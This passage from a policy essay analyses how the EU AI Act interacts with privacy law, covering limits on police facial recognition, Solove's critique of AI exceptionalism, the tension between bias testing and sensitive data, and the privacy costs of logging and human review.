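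The choice of questions matters. In *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 24 AI practitioners without privacy expertise assessed product ideas using a guide based on the 12 risks from the earlier taxonomy. Thirteen privacy experts rated the assessments highly, especially those by practitioners who also received suggestions from a language model. Every participant had some form of guide, so the experiment does not show how much having one helped. The AI Office could include similar prompts in the questionnaire it has to write for the rights assessments. A question about where applicants' answers come from might lead an insurer to think of people like X.

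The Act protects privacy most strongly by limiting biometric systems. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data.

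Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that searches of recorded footage have looser rules. Police must request approval within 48 hours when looking for a particular suspect, but they need no approval to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime.

These limits protect people whom a system would identify correctly, and whom neither a careful overseer nor a robust model can protect. They are therefore a good argument for the AI Act as a whole but a weaker one for the three duties. A country that copied Articles 13 to 15 without the bans or the GDPR would do little about most of the harms in the table.

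### Solove's case for repairing privacy law

If AI laws depend on privacy law, they share its weaknesses. Solove argues in his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* that these weaknesses are serious and that AI mostly makes old problems worse. Most privacy laws deal poorly with scraping and with data collection that supposedly rests on consent. Inference weakens them further because it lets a company generate information it never collected. A bank that did not dare ask an applicant for her medical records could infer much the same facts from her payments.

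Some of these objections would remain even if the predictions were more accurate. When a program predicts that the applicant will default, the bank judges her for something she has not done. Solove thinks such predictions reduce respect for people's ability to choose how they act. Automated decisions also favour facts that a company can measure over details that make a person's case unusual. A human overseer may notice such details, but only if they are in the file.

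Solove opposes "AI exceptionalism", the view that AI's privacy issues are so unusual that the law should treat them separately. If he is right, a law that applies only to AI systems will miss much of the problem. The company that sold the pharmacy data could keep selling it to buyers who use spreadsheets instead of AI, and the bank's notice to the applicant would not affect the sale.

By contrast, Eric Goldman, a law professor whom Solove quotes, thinks privacy experts lack the knowledge to make policy outside their field and fears they will make avoidable errors if privacy law keeps expanding. His concern is a good reason to have specialists set tests for a medical device's accuracy or a scoring program's resistance to attack. But scraping and consent are central subjects of privacy law, so it doesn't justify leaving them to AI law.

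Solove's argument applies most strongly to the United States, where state privacy laws contain only narrow provisions on automation. Colorado's new Act, for example, will let a rejected applicant correct a wrong date but not a prediction. EU law is stronger because the GDPR covers inferences about people and the Court of Justice has interpreted its rules on automated decisions broadly. But Europe also faces two problems that Solove warns about: the rewards for successful AI can overwhelm regulators, and an unlawfully trained algorithm is difficult to destroy in practice.

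Solove accepts that reform could come through new AI laws as well as changes to old ones, and is concerned with what those laws cover. A new law could fix much of what Solove criticises, but only if it addressed collection and inference rather than just the finished system. The European Commission and the EDPB are working on joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that a final version could be ready by the end of the year.

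### When the duties require more personal data

Some measures that protect people from AI require more information about those people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the conflict between fairness and privacy the sharpest of those it examines, because testing a system for bias against a group requires knowing who belongs to that group.

The smaller the group, the more people's data a test needs. Suppose a bank's program approves 40 per cent of majority applicants and 34 per cent of minority applicants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the bank must know the ethnicity of roughly

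*N* = 7.84 × [0.24 ÷ (1 − *m*) + 0.2244 ÷ *m*] ÷ 0.06²

applicants, where *m* is the minority's share of all applicants. The figures 0.24 and 0.2244 are each approval rate multiplied by the corresponding refusal rate. The result is about 2,000 applicants if the groups are the same size, 10,300 if the minority makes up 5 per cent and 49,400 if it makes up 1 per cent. The bank could manage with fewer if it already knew which applicants belonged to the minority, but that is the information it lacks.

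The 2026 omnibus lets more organisations collect such data. The European Union justified this in a recital by arguing that deployers can also cause bias and that bias can arise outside high-risk systems, for example in tools that assess applications for public permits. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the new permission does not oblige anyone to test for bias.

The extension was a central concern in the January 2026 joint opinion of the EU's data protection authorities, according to Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. The authorities wanted sensitive data to be used only where it was strictly necessary and the risk from bias was sufficiently serious. Legislators adopted the strict necessity test. For the newly added organisations, they also required that the bias be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful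 discrimination, but they set no separate threshold for how serious the effect must be.

One safeguard bars an organisation that uses the permission from transferring the sensitive data to other parties or letting them access it, which could make the tests less trustworthy. Read literally, it could stop a bank from giving applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor for hiring tools. The bank might be able to let an auditor inspect its method and totals without seeing individual records. This would protect applicants' data, but the auditor would have to trust the bank's classification of each applicant.

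Oversight also creates records. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For remote biometric identification, the log must include:

- when each use began and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input data that produced a match;
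- who verified the result.

These entries let an investigator check whether two people reviewed a match. But when a system wrongly matches a passer-by, the log may keep that person's image for months, along with evidence of where they were. The Act does not require the log to keep images of people who matched nobody.

Human review itself reduces privacy, because the reviewer sees the applicant's file. A loan officer who needs to know that the program used pharmacy payments may also learn what the applicant bought. The bank could hide the details and show only that pharmacy payments influenced the score. The officer could then object to the use of those payments without learning about the applicant's illness, but could not tell whether the program had interpreted them correctly.
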